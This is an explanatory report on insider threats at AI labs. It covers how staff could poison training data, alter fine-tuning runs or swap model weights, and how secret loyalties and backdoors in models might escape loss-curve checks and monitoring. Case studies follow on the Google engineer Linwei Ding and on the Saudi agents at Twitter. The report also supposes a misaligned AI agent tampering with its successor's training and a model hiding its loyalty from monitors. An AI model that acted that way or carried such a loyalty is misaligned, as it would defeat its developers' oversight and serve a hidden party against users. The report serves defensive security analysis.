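# Insiders at AI labs and tampering with training data or model weights

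## How a frontier model is built and where an employee could change it

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Only a handful of companies build them, and most of what these companies own is files: training data, code, records of past experiments and, above all, the weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Staff need access to these files to do their work. An insider is someone who has legitimate access to an organisation's systems or premises and misuses that access.

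Known spies at technology companies copied things such as designs, source code or users' personal details. Nobody has published a case of a state's agent altering a frontier model. But some people who can read a model's training data can also write to it, so what would it take for a spy to change a model as well as copy it?

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality, which is freedom from unauthorised reading, from integrity, which is freedom from secret or unauthorised change. In *AI Integrity*, a report for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that integrity has had far too little attention. The research institute RAND has published a framework for protecting weights from theft, but Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for tampering. Defenders can watch for theft because a thief has to move a very large file out of the company's network.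 Someone who alters a model need not take anything out, because the company itself finishes the altered model and delivers it to customers.

### From raw text to a released model

Developers start by collecting text and code, much of it from the public web. A frontier model trains on trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is too much for people to read, so programs filter it. They remove duplicates, spam and poor pages, and some check for text that an attacker may have planted.

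Pre-training comes next. It is the first and largest training stage, and the task is simple: given some text, predict the next token. The usual measure of how badly the model does is the loss. If p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token of a test text, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on up to N tokens, then

loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

and the loss falls as the predictions improve. The training program adjusts the weights a little at each step to push it down. Every so often the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that point in training, and engineers log the loss on text that they have kept out of the training data. Plotted over time, these values make a curve whose shape an experienced team knows well.

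A model fresh from pre-training can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Post-training, the later stages on smaller and mostly private data, shapes how it behaves. Writers supply good answers for it to imitate, raters pick the better of two replies, and programs mark its attempts at problems with checkable solutions. The rating or mark serves as a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make outputs with higher rewards more likely. Each such job is a fine-tuning run, which continues training from an existing checkpoint on a chosen dataset. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of that year's International AI Safety Report, capability improvements increasingly come from post-training.

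Staff then test what the model can do and how it responds to dangerous or sensitive requests, and someone senior approves the release. Engineers copy the approved checkpoint to the servers that handle customer requests. Training usually continues after that, and the lab releases updated versions at intervals.

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, now do much of this work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) draws on the labs' disclosures to report that agents write most of the research code, generate and filter pre-training data, and supply rewards in post-training. At Anthropic, monitoring programs flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Humans still make the consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. The figures come from the labs and rely on their own measures.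 If these figures are roughly right, a change to code or data can now reach a model without any colleague having read it.

### What an employee could change

Broadly, an employee could change a dataset, a fine-tuning run or a checkpoint. Labs disclose little about who holds which permissions, and practice surely differs between labs.

Many people contribute to a dataset. Data engineers collect and clean it, researchers assemble the smaller sets for post-training, and outside firms supply examples and ratings. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, a paper that applies personnel security methods to AI, Martin and Mercer (2025) write that many of the people who do fine-tuning work for technology companies are poorly paid gig workers whose values are largely unknown. Data poisoning is an unauthorised change to a dataset, in which somebody adds or alters training examples so that the model learns something its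 developer did not intend. Somebody can also do this indirectly by weakening the filters that screen the data, so that they let through examples they would previously have blocked.

If someone edits a stored file, a storage system that keeps versions will hold both the old file and the new one, along with the time of the edit and the account that made it. The finished model gives an investigator much less evidence. A bad line of code in ordinary software stays in a file where someone can find it, but training blends each example into the weights with all the others, and Banerjee and Aarne expect no obvious trace of tampering there. An inquiry therefore depends heavily on whether the lab kept the exact data it trained on, and it may not have, since that data can run to trillions of tokens from many sources.

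Fewer people can start or edit a fine-tuning run on an important model. They are mainly the researchers and engineers who do post-training, plus whoever administers the computing cluster. A configuration file names the starting checkpoint, the dataset, the source of the reward and the settings. An insider could start a run that nobody approved, or alter one of those entries in an approved run. Runs use scarce computing time, so they tend to be well recorded. The scheduling system records the job and the account that started it, and the configuration, the loss curve and the resulting checkpoint are normally kept. But researchers start odd experimental runs all the time, and a record only helps if somebody compares it with what the team had agreed.

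An altered experimental copy also does little harm while it stays an experiment. It becomes dangerous when the lab mistakes it for the official model or builds the next version on it. The step from experiment to release therefore deserves more of a defender's attention than the ability to fine-tune, which a research lab can hardly take away from its researchers.

An attacker who uses AI agents leaves another trace, the instructions given to them. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Banerjee expects that an attacker would hand the technical work to an automated AI researcher. The attacker would then only write messages in more or less plain language, which Banerjee thinks will be easier to monitor than the agents themselves. This holds only if the lab logs its employees' conversations with its own models and the attacker cannot switch the logging off.

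The training program does nearly all of the legitimate writing to checkpoints, followed by the people who administer the storage and those who move a model to the machines that serve customers. An unauthorised change is any difference between the file that training produced and the file the lab then tests, builds on or releases. Access logs should show who touched the changed file, and it would no longer match the stored hash, a short fingerprint computed from the original.

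Crude damage to the weights is easy to catch even without a hash. Banerjee and Aarne consider setting weights to zero, which is obvious on inspection, and adding random noise, which makes the loss jump noticeably from the logged curve. They worry more about a swap, in which an attacker separately trains an altered model and replaces the genuine one with it, leaving a file that doesn't look damaged.

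The loss log may miss a swap because it records an average over the test text. If a share f of that text triggers the altered behaviour, and the loss on that share rises by d, the average loss rises by f × d. Random noise worsens predictions everywhere, so f is 1 and the full rise d appears in the log. If the trigger never occurs in the test text, f is 0 and the altered behaviour adds nothing to the average loss, however bad it is. A real swap would probably shift other predictions slightly too, so there might still be a hint of it in the log. But ordinary fine-tuning also produces small shifts, so comparing files is a much more reliable check than comparing losses.

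Whether an attacker needs an employee depends on the stage. Anyone can publish a web page or a code repository, and a developer that collects training data from the web will collect that too. Banerjee and Aarne cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories. They report that the text ended up in the training data of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, and let users get past the model's safety rules. Their source is a write-up that Pliny co-wrote, so the evidence comes at least partly from the attacker. Outsiders cannot tell whether their text will survive the developer's filters or have the effect they want, although experiments suggest that a small amount can be enough.

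Post-training data mostly comes from private sources, so someone usually has to be inside the lab to alter it. However, some post-training datasets are public, and some labs learn from their users' feedback. Unlike outsiders, insiders can see the filters and can tamper with a much smaller dataset, in which each example has more influence. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that labs vet this data less strictly than web data because they associate poisoning with outsiders. They offer no survey of lab practice to support this, but a defender can check it at their own company in an afternoon.

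An employee could also help an outside attacker without changing any data, code or weights, by leaking how the lab filters its training data. Someone who knows how a filter works can more easily get text past it. A breach of confidentiality that looks like ordinary espionage can therefore lead to a breach of integrity, and a lab that finds its filtering code has leaked has to worry about poisoned training data as well as a competitor's gain.

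### A worse model or a disloyal one

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity by the attacker's goal. Sabotage makes the model less able, less reliable or more expensive to run. Subversion leaves it working but makes it serve someone else.

Banerjee and Aarne regard sabotage as the easier of the two to detect, since labs measure performance constantly. That seems right for large losses but is less clear for small ones, because a lab has no untampered copy of its model to compare with, and training runs often come out a few points below expectations for innocent reasons. They doubt that states would spend much on sabotaging models today, but expect the incentive to grow if AI becomes central to weapons. They cite Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, as an example of a state operation against military technology. They also find it quite plausible that somebody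 could slow a lab down by planting bugs in its training software, but leave this out of their analysis.

A mild form of subversion is a general political slant, which evaluators can detect by asking enough questions on sensitive topics. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, is harder to find because testers who never happen to use the trigger see a normal model. For example, a coding model might write sound code for everyone except a certain government agency.

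A secret loyalty, as Banerjee and Aarne use the term, is a hidden disposition to advance one party's interests that needs no trigger. The model would have to judge for itself when it had an opportunity to act and when it was safer to behave normally. They argue that a secret loyalty differs from a backdoor mainly in how capable the model is, and that the tampering might look much the same. A method that produces only a crude backdoor today could therefore produce something worse in a stronger model.

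Studies use the term "secret loyalty" differently, which can mislead anyone who compares them. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* (Kwon et al., 2026) says a model has one when someone has deliberately caused it to advance a specific actor's interests without telling operators, auditors and users. The paper calls that actor the principal, who may be a state, a company or an executive. A loyalty can have a narrow trigger, so the definition includes some of what others would call backdoors. The paper places each case on two scales, one for how wide a range of situations triggers the loyalty and one for how freely the model chooses what to do about it. A demonstration with a narrow trigger and a fixed response is weak evidence about a model that acts on its loyalty in many situations and devises its own schemes.

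A secret loyalty, as Kwon and colleagues define it, must also be intentional. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI described this as unintended. If so, it was not a secret loyalty, though from outside it could have passed for one. Behaviour alone may not show whether anyone tampered with a model, so an investigator needs the records of who changed what.

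Banerjee and Aarne thought that the models of early 2026 lacked the awareness and intelligence to scheme for anyone, as the fuller kind of secret loyalty would require. Banerjee's later essay, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, sets out three conditions for such a loyalty to be a serious threat. The attacker must be able to train in the intended loyalty, the model must be able to hide it, and the model must be capable enough, and used in the right places, to do serious harm. He considers the first condition met or nearly so, and expects models to meet the third once they can carry out AI research on their own. He is least sure about the second, because a lab can monitor a model's written reasoning and every message it sends, which no employer can do with a human sleeper agent.

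Later training may also gradually undo an attacker's change. If someone alters a model nine months into a year of training, for example, it still goes through three months of legitimate training. This makes the last stages before release the most important to guard. Labs keep updating models after release, however, which gives old changes more chances to fade and new attackers more chances to tamper with the model.

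### Who the insider might be

The word "insider" covers several kinds of people. A recruited employee is already on the staff when an outside party persuades, pays or pressures them to act for it. A planted employee takes the job, or a trusted role in a project, to act for an outside party. Other insiders act for no outside party and are motivated by a grievance, a conviction or a wish for gain. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), also includes people who do harm unwittingly, and lists espionage and sabotage as separate kinds of damage.

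According to Martin and Mercer, most known insiders turned after they were hired, and deliberate infiltration is less common. This is a reason not to rely on pre-employment background checks, which can only detect problems that already exist. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) reports that outsiders had recruited or induced 157 insiders, or 14.0% of its collection, which implies a total of about 1,120. A larger group, 21.3%, colluded with at least one outsider. These outsiders were not necessarily foreign states, and none of this evidence is about AI labs. Such collections also include only insiders who were caught, and a professionally trained infiltrator is presumably better at avoiding detection than a disgruntled clerk.

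Insiders recruited and directed by a capable outside power may be rare, but Martin and Mercer judge that they have the greatest potential to cause harm. A lone engineer may be able to plant a hidden behaviour in a coding model but have no use for it, whereas an intelligence service can supply the expertise, wait years for the result and put it to use.

An insider's rank matters as well as their motive. A junior engineer on a training team has direct access to data, pipelines and weights, and attracts little notice. An executive may never open a training file, but can often override a security control, explain unusual access as a business need and pressure the people who would investigate. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives for scrutiny for these reasons, and they worry about what a chief executive might be tempted to do with a far more capable system than today's. The two kinds of insider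 therefore call for different defences. Requiring a second person to approve changes will hinder the engineer, but may do very little against an executive who can fire that person.

Banerjee has since put company leaders and states at the top of his list. In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, he estimates that about 25 people are high-priority candidates for the person a secretly loyal model would serve, including senior officials of rival states and heads of AI companies. Adding every technical insider with access to training infrastructure brings the number to perhaps 500 to 2,000. He finds this encouraging because auditors could test a model for loyalty to each of them by name. The numbers are rough guesses, and the method would miss loyalty to anyone not on the list or to an organisation the auditors had not thought of.

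### How likely an attack is

Banerjee and Aarne rate four kinds of attacker. They consider states the most likely to attack the integrity of an AI system, given their resources, motives and record of operations against other critical technology. States are held back mainly by the diplomatic consequences of being caught. Banerjee and Aarne call insiders "moderately likely" to attack, because the threat of prosecution deters them but legitimate access and knowledge of the systems make success more feasible. They give terrorist organisations the same rating but a lower chance of success. A misaligned AI agent, one whose goals differ from its developer's, might tamper with the training of its successor. They thought current models probably could not do this but later ones might. They leave out criminal gangs because ransomware is more profitable.

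These ratings are judgements. Banerjee and Aarne give no probability or time period for "moderately likely". There is no public case of a state's agent altering a frontier model, so a probability can't be calculated from past cases. The lack of public cases could mean that nobody has tried, or that somebody succeeded and nobody noticed.

The categories also overlap, as they acknowledge. An employee recruited by a foreign service fits both the state and insider categories, which have different ratings. A lab would probably be sensible to use the higher rating, because if states are the most likely attackers and outsiders mostly can't reach post-training data, recruiting or planting an employee is one of the obvious ways for them to get access.

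The legal deterrent is also less certain than it looks. Banerjee and Aarne note that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies where a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as they know, no court has decided whether that law covers an employee who subverts a model using access the company granted.

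## The Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied thousands of pages about the company's AI supercomputers while he was trying to start a business in China. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, and in August the judge threw out the espionage convictions. No one has shown that Ding altered anything, but his trial produced an unusually detailed public account of how a company that trains frontier models monitors its staff and what it failed to notice.

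### From Google to a start-up of his own

Ding came from China to the United States in 2010 for a master's degree and worked at two chip-design companies before he joined Google in May 2019. According to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026), he worked on software to make graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most AI developers train their models on, more efficient for machine learning. He also worked on Google's own AI chips, Tensor Processing Units, and on clustering, which links thousands of chips to train one model.

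In a long account of the trial, the magazine The Wire China describes Ding as a mid-level engineer who took notes on everything from data centres to a self-help book. In August 2020 he began talking to a recruiter in China, who put him in touch with six companies over the next year and a half, without much success. In April 2022 the recruiter introduced him to Yuan Ye, the chairman of Rongshu, a Beijing start-up that wanted a chief technology officer. They spoke in May. On 21 May Ding uploaded 129 files of notes and screenshots from internal Google documents to a personal account, and over the following two months he brought the total to nearly 600. Rongshu offered him the job in June, at about $14,000 a month, and he accepted while staying at Google.

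In August 2022 Yuan asked whether Ding could tell Rongshu's software team about an internal Google library. Ding replied that it would be better to wait until he was back in China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding said that the documents were restricted, but that a person's knowledge was not restricted after he left the job. The exchange shows that Yuan was interested in what Ding knew, but not that he asked for the files.

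After the release of ChatGPT, Ding and Yuan planned a supercomputer for training large language models. Investors turned them down in April 2023, one because the pitch lacked technical detail. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), prosecutors told the jury that Ding uploaded more Google documents when investors wanted more detail. Ding left Rongshu in April and set up his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology.

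MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, accepted Ding that summer. Prosecutors said he had listed a Google vice president he had never met as a referee, and had given an email address for the referee that Ding himself controlled. In November 2023 he told investors on stage in Beijing that Zhisuan could copy and upgrade Google's computing platform. He was also trying to win state-owned companies as customers, and around the start of December he applied to a Shanghai government programme that recruits technical talent from abroad.

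### How Google found out

In early December 2023, Google's security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files from his work computer to a personal account. Some held information about Google employees, so the staff suspected that he was about to leave and take colleagues with him. An investigator called him on 8 December, while he was in China, and Ding said that he had no other job. He signed a statement saying that he had deleted any confidential Google documents from his own devices, and the investigator closed the case.

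The Justice Department's press release on the verdict, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, adds that Ding downloaded the stolen material to his personal computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He resigned on 26 December, so he apparently downloaded it after signing.

Around 28 December, someone outside Google who has not been publicly identified told the company about the presentation in Beijing. Within an hour, Google cut off Ding's access to its internal network. The next morning he entered the campus on a guest badge, failed to log in, and deleted thousands of files from his laptop before Google locked it. Google's logs recorded the deletions. The company went to the FBI on 5 January 2024, and agents searched his house a day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

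Nineteen months had passed since the first upload. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft, but according to the trial testimony, Google detected only a small part of it, misread the motive and closed the case before an outsider told it to look again.

Security staff gave two explanations in court. They said Ding's copies lacked identifying information that a monitoring program used to recognise internal documents, and they cited the volume of data. Google's systems log about 3 trillion data points on employees' activity each day, and the software that tracks uploads and downloads records about 6 million events.

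An invented error rate shows what 6 million events a day does to a monitoring team. Suppose a program wrongly flags one innocent event in 10,000, which would be quite good. Then

6,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 600 false alarms a day

or about 208,000 over the 346 days between Ding's first upload and his last. The government counted 1,255 documents in those uploads. If each made one event and the program caught all of them, about one alarm in 166 would still have been real. Actual systems rank their alarms, so the odds may have been better than this, but an analyst would have had to clear a great many innocent colleagues before reaching Ding.

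Google also did not flag a mismatch between Ding's badge records and his laptop's location. While he was in China, an intern occasionally swiped Ding's badge at the office at his request, but the laptop's network address showed that it was in China. The intern testified that people at Google often swiped badges for each other after the company began requiring office attendance.

### The charges and the defence

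The first indictment, in March 2024, charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft (Fortune, 2024). In February 2025, prosecutors replaced it with one that sorted the material into seven categories and charged him with one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each.

Published figures for what he took vary, mostly because they count different things. The government counted 1,255 uploaded documents in total, or roughly 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors claimed only 105 of those documents (about 8%) as trade secrets. These came to 2,425 pages (about 17%), which explains the Justice Department's "more than two thousand pages". Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives more than 500 files, a figure that seems to come from the first indictment. The second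 indictment alleged more than 1,000, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

In US law, a trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Stealing one for somebody else's economic benefit carries up to ten years in prison. Economic espionage carries up to fifteen, but the prosecution must also prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body acting for it. According to Courthouse News, Ding argued before the trial that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft, and the judge, Vince Chhabria, replied that the statute doesn't require that. Chhabria also rejected the argument that Ding had to have disclosed the secrets to someone.

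At trial, the defence said Ding had kept personal notes to remember his own work. His lawyers argued that looking for another job and starting a company on the side might make him a bad employee, but that neither was a crime. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the documents to anyone.

His lawyers also denied that the documents were trade secrets. More than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the 105 documents, some documents had no confidentiality notice, and Google's patents had made part of the content public. A defence expert thought it very implausible that anyone could rebuild the system, or even parts of it, from the documents. The government's experts replied that the documents would let Ding skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years. Both sides could be right, since documents that aren't enough to rebuild a system may still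 save an experienced engineer a lot of time.

The jurors had to mark on the verdict form which documents were trade secrets that Ding had stolen. For the espionage counts, they also had to find that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body it controlled. They convicted him on all 14 counts after about three hours.

### The verdict the judge undid

Chhabria had doubted the espionage charges before the trial. In June 2025 he let them go ahead but wrote that the claim that Ding meant to benefit China rather than himself "seems dubious", according to *USA v. Ding*, the news service Law360's page on the case. After the verdict Ding asked for an acquittal or a new trial. In June 2026 Chhabria rejected Ding's complaint that prosecutors had kept people of Chinese descent off the jury, and then upheld the theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding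 loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes Chhabria as finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

To show that Ding also meant to benefit the Chinese state, prosecutors relied on his dealings with state bodies in autumn 2023, but the uploads they had charged him over were made between May 2022 and April 2023. They argued that he had planned all along to make his company succeed by working with the government. Chhabria thought it very hard to infer his intent in April from what he did in September or October.

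Prosecutors also pointed to the December 2023 download, when Ding was certainly seeking state customers. But they had never told the jury that the download was itself a theft, and the judge would not let them change their case after the verdict. On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's view that by late 2023 Ding had at most developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". The ruling therefore rests partly on how prosecutors framed the case, and it doesn't establish that Ding would have refused to help the state.

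An older case, unrelated to AI, has a clearer link to a government. Xu Jiaqiang pleaded guilty to stealing source code from his former employer and was sentenced to five years in prison. He meant to benefit China's National Health and Family Planning Commission, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced for Economic Espionage and Theft of a Trade Secret*.

Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September 2026 to twelve months less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Any earlier report that calls Ding "sentenced" is wrong. The defence had asked for three months of home confinement. The prosecution wanted 70 months, according to *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, from the Vietnamese news site Soha, which is the only source for that figure. Ding must also pay Google about $189,000 and a fine. Mint puts the fine at $25,000, but *Former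 Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) and Soha both put it at $2,500.

The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is also appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

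On 19 October 2026, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the incubator MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. It said that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed capital for a stake in the company. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reports that MiraclePlus denies having invested, but The Wire China describes an investment agreement for a 7% stake that Ding signed in November 2023. The sanctions are an executive decision and don't resolve the questions the espionage trial left open.

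As the rulings stand, Ding was an insider who acted for his own gain. A Chinese company courted him for a job, but no court has found that anyone recruited him to steal, and his behaviour shows little sign of professional handling. He advertised Google's technology from a stage, which an intelligence service would presumably have told its agent not to do. Ding lasted nineteen months, but that is a poor guide to how long a trained agent would last, and probably an underestimate.

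### Whether he could have changed a model

The seven categories covered the design of Google's chips, the software that lets them communicate, the software that coordinates thousands of them, and a custom network card. Neither the Justice Department's account of the trial nor The Wire China's mentions that Ding could write to a training dataset, start or edit a training run, or replace a checkpoint. This is only weak evidence that he couldn't, because prosecutors had to prove what he took and had no reason to establish what else he could have done.

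Ding's ability to read the documents is weak evidence about whether he could also edit training data. It seems very unlikely that Google lets 160,000 people edit its training data, no matter how many of them can open a design document. Ding's read access was also limited, since Google's systems blocked some of the pages he tried to open in his last days there.

Ding's job is more relevant here than what he read. An engineer who writes software for training clusters presumably submits changes to it, and the models trained on those clusters depend on that software. The main risk from such a person would be the kind of sabotage that Banerjee and Aarne set aside, in which bugs slow a lab's training or make it unreliable. Making a model loyal to someone looks much harder from the same position, because software that moves numbers between chips normally has nothing to do with the content of the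 training examples. This is all inferred from a job description, and nobody has alleged that Ding altered any of Google's software or thought of doing so.

### Watching for copying and watching for alteration

The trial dealt only with copying, so any account of how Google's monitoring would have handled an alteration is also inference. Software that looks for copying records what leaves the company's devices and where it goes, and checks for signs that the material is confidential. Engineers rarely have a good reason to put internal documents in a private account, which makes copying easier to spot. An alteration involves no such upload, and the insider may be using an account that the company gave them for editing files.

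If Ding had been a data engineer and had changed a post-training dataset, there would have been no alert about 66 files and, most likely, no outside tip, which came only because he was selling what he had taken. An employee who has altered a model for a foreign state can keep quiet, while a thief who wants to profit from stolen designs has to show them to somebody, or at least boast of them.

The mismatch between laptop and badge would still have existed if he had been tampering with models instead of stealing secrets, because it didn't depend on what he did on the laptop. Such signs (a second employer, unexplained travel, lying about one's location) are useful for detecting both thieves and saboteurs. Google had several of them but failed to connect them.

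A monitor that watches for copying might also catch some of the preparation for tampering. For example, an employee might send the lab's filtering code to an outside expert, or bring in a separately trained model to replace the real one, and a file that large should be easy to notice as it comes in. The monitor would have much less to detect if the employee used only the lab's own data and machines.

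Tampering may also give a company fewer chances to catch an insider. Ding uploaded 1,255 documents, and Google could have noticed any of those uploads, but an alteration might take a single edit. Because colleagues make legitimate edits to the same files every day, an alarm that went off at every dataset change would be useless. But if a team approved 40 changes to a dataset in a week and the storage system recorded 41, somebody should look at the extra one, even if it seems ordinary and a trusted colleague made it.

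Once Google knew whom to investigate, investigators used its logs to reconstruct individual uploads and deletions. Logs of edits to a dataset could help in the same way, but a lab that discovered an alteration after nineteen months might already have released the model and built its successor from it.

A lab that suspects tampering can investigate without questioning or alerting the employee, because the data, run records and checkpoints that would show an alteration are on its own machines, if it has kept them. Google did not have this advantage in December 2023. It could not inspect the devices that held Ding's copies, so it had to ask him whether he had deleted them, and it took his word.

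## Saudi agents at Twitter and North Korean remote workers

No court has found that anyone recruited Ding to steal from Google. A jury did find that a Twitter employee had acted as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia, and prosecutors accuse a colleague of doing the same on a much larger scale. Both men already worked at Twitter when a Saudi official began courting them. North Korean programmers instead apply for remote jobs under other people's names, mostly to earn wages for the state.

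### How Saudi Arabia recruited two Twitter employees

Twitter hired Ahmad Abouammo, a US citizen, in 2013 to work with prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. Half of Twitter's users in the region were in Saudi Arabia, so his job included dealing with important Saudis. In June 2014 he arranged a tour of the San Francisco office for some Saudi entrepreneurs. According to the Ninth Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Abouammo* (2024), the visitors included Bader Binasaker, the "right-hand-man" of Mohammed bin Salman, now Saudi Arabia's crown prince.

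Binasaker began with ordinary requests, such as asking Twitter to verify the prince's account. Abouammo's job included handling requests like these, so a colleague would have had trouble telling the start of the recruitment from routine customer service.

In December 2014 the two men met in London, where Binasaker gave Abouammo a Hublot watch that he later tried to sell for $42,000. Twitter's rules barred staff from accepting gifts worth more than $100. The two men also talked about @mujtahidd, an anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption. About a week later Abouammo looked up the email address behind it, and he returned to the account on six more days before the end of February.

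That month Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had recently opened in his father's name. Abouammo left Twitter in May 2015, but Binasaker sent him another $100,000 in July and $100,000 more in January 2016. When the July payment arrived, Abouammo asked Binasaker whether he needed anything from Twitter.

Ali Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer who helped keep the site running, met Binasaker through Abouammo. *Criminal Complaint* (Wu, 2019), the FBI affidavit behind the charges, describes what followed, but its account of Alzabarah remains an allegation because he has not stood trial. In February 2015 Ahmed Almutairi, who ran a Saudi social media marketing company, phoned Alzabarah, had dinner with him and received his CV. On 14 May Alzabarah flew to Washington for less than twelve hours, while Binasaker was there with a Saudi delegation. A week later Alzabarah looked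 up @mujtahidd.

Wu listed no payment to Alzabarah, although the Justice Department (2019) said both men had acted for money and other benefits. In private notes, Alzabarah wrote that he wanted a permanent position to secure his family's future. He also complained that others had taken credit for his work, and said a phone call to the right man could solve a problem of his father's. An employer watching only for unexplained wealth would have missed most of these motives.

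### What they could see and whether they needed to

Wu wrote that neither man's job required him to see users' private data. But Twitter gave managers in Abouammo's role a tool called Profile Viewer to assess complaints and requests for verification, according to trial evidence described in a 2022 order by the judge, Edward Chen. The tool displayed a user's email address, phone number and IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection.

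So Abouammo probably needed the tool, but not to look up @mujtahidd. It is less clear whether he needed it to look up @HSANATT, the other account in the case. Binasaker had complained that the account impersonated a Saudi official, and passing on such complaints was part of Abouammo's job. But he looked up its email address after Twitter had suspended it, when there was apparently nothing left to assess.

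Alzabarah could see more than Abouammo, including a log of everything a user did on Twitter. A Twitter security engineer told the FBI that Alzabarah might have kept his access to Profile Viewer from an earlier arrangement, and that his job of keeping the site running didn't involve looking at individual accounts. Alzabarah had opened no private user data for almost three months before 21 May 2015. Between then and 18 November, he opened the data of more than 6,000 users, including at least 33 whose details Saudi police had requested through Twitter's emergency procedure.

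On 14 June he opened the data of about 5,502 users in less than twelve hours, or roughly one every eight seconds. Wu thought he might have used bulk searches. A limit on how many accounts an employee can open in a day should have stopped him or at least raised an alarm. The same limit would not have stopped or flagged Abouammo, who opened one account on seven days in about ten weeks. Someone tampering with a model may need only one edit, so their activity would probably look more like Abouammo's.

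The evidence that Alzabarah passed information on is fairly strong. On 6 June he looked up four users, and within five hours Binasaker saved a note about them in his email account. The note gave one user's latest login time. Twitter had answered a Saudi police request about that user before that login, so the time must have come from somewhere else. The FBI has no evidence this direct against Abouammo. Investigators did not recover his WhatsApp messages to Binasaker, and the judge acknowledged that the evidence that he passed on data was circumstantial.

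This kind of spying can put people in danger. Two people familiar with the case said Alzabarah had looked up Omar Abdulaziz, according to the NZ Herald. Abdulaziz was a confidant of Jamal Khashoggi, the Saudi journalist whom Saudi agents killed in 2018.

Prosecutors charged both men over reading data and did not accuse either of altering it. In the episode closest to tampering, Alzabarah opened @mujtahidd's data on 27 and 28 September 2015, and on the second day the account's owner reported that somebody had hacked it. Wu noted the timing but did not say that Alzabarah was responsible. An engineer who keeps a site running can presumably change some of its systems, and the equivalent person at an AI lab might administer the computers that train models. But Saudi Arabia wanted names, which Alzabarah could get without changing anything.

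### How Twitter found out

Twitter learned about Alzabarah from Western intelligence officials, who told its executives near the end of 2015 that the Saudis were grooming him, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Saudis' Image Makers*, an extract from a New York Times investigation. Twitter's systems had been recording his lookups since May and, as at Google, the logs proved very useful once somebody knew which employee's activity to check.

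Twitter confronted him on 2 December. He admitted opening the data but said he had done it out of curiosity. The company put him on leave, took his laptop and escorted him out. FBI agents watched him that evening as he drove around with an associate, who phoned Binasaker. At seven the next morning he boarded a plane with his wife and daughter, and he resigned by email on the way to Saudi Arabia. PBS's *How Saudi Arabia Weaponized Twitter to Target MBS Critics* reports instead that Twitter fired him, and that there was no evidence at the time that he had shared anything. Within a month he was working for a foundation that Binasaker ran.

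Abouammo had left about six months earlier, apparently without arousing suspicion. FBI agents visited his home in Seattle in October 2018, on the day the New York Times published its investigation. He told them that the watch was worth about $500 and that a payment of $100,000 was for consulting. When they asked for proof, he went upstairs and emailed them an invoice. The file's metadata showed that he had created it while they waited.

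According to Wu, Twitter tightened its controls after December 2015 so that only staff who needed user information for their work could open it. Peiter Zatko, who led security at Twitter from 2020 to 2022, later alleged that about half of its 10,000 employees still had access to live systems and user data, and that nobody logged what engineers did in those systems. Twitter did log the use of Profile Viewer, since those logs were evidence at trial, but a company can log one tool without logging the systems behind it.

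### How the prosecutions ended

In August 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo on six counts, covering acting as a foreign agent, fraud, conspiracy, money laundering and falsifying a record. It acquitted him on five other fraud counts. Chen sentenced him to 42 months in prison. The Justice Department described Alzabarah, who remained out of reach in Saudi Arabia, as "even more culpable".

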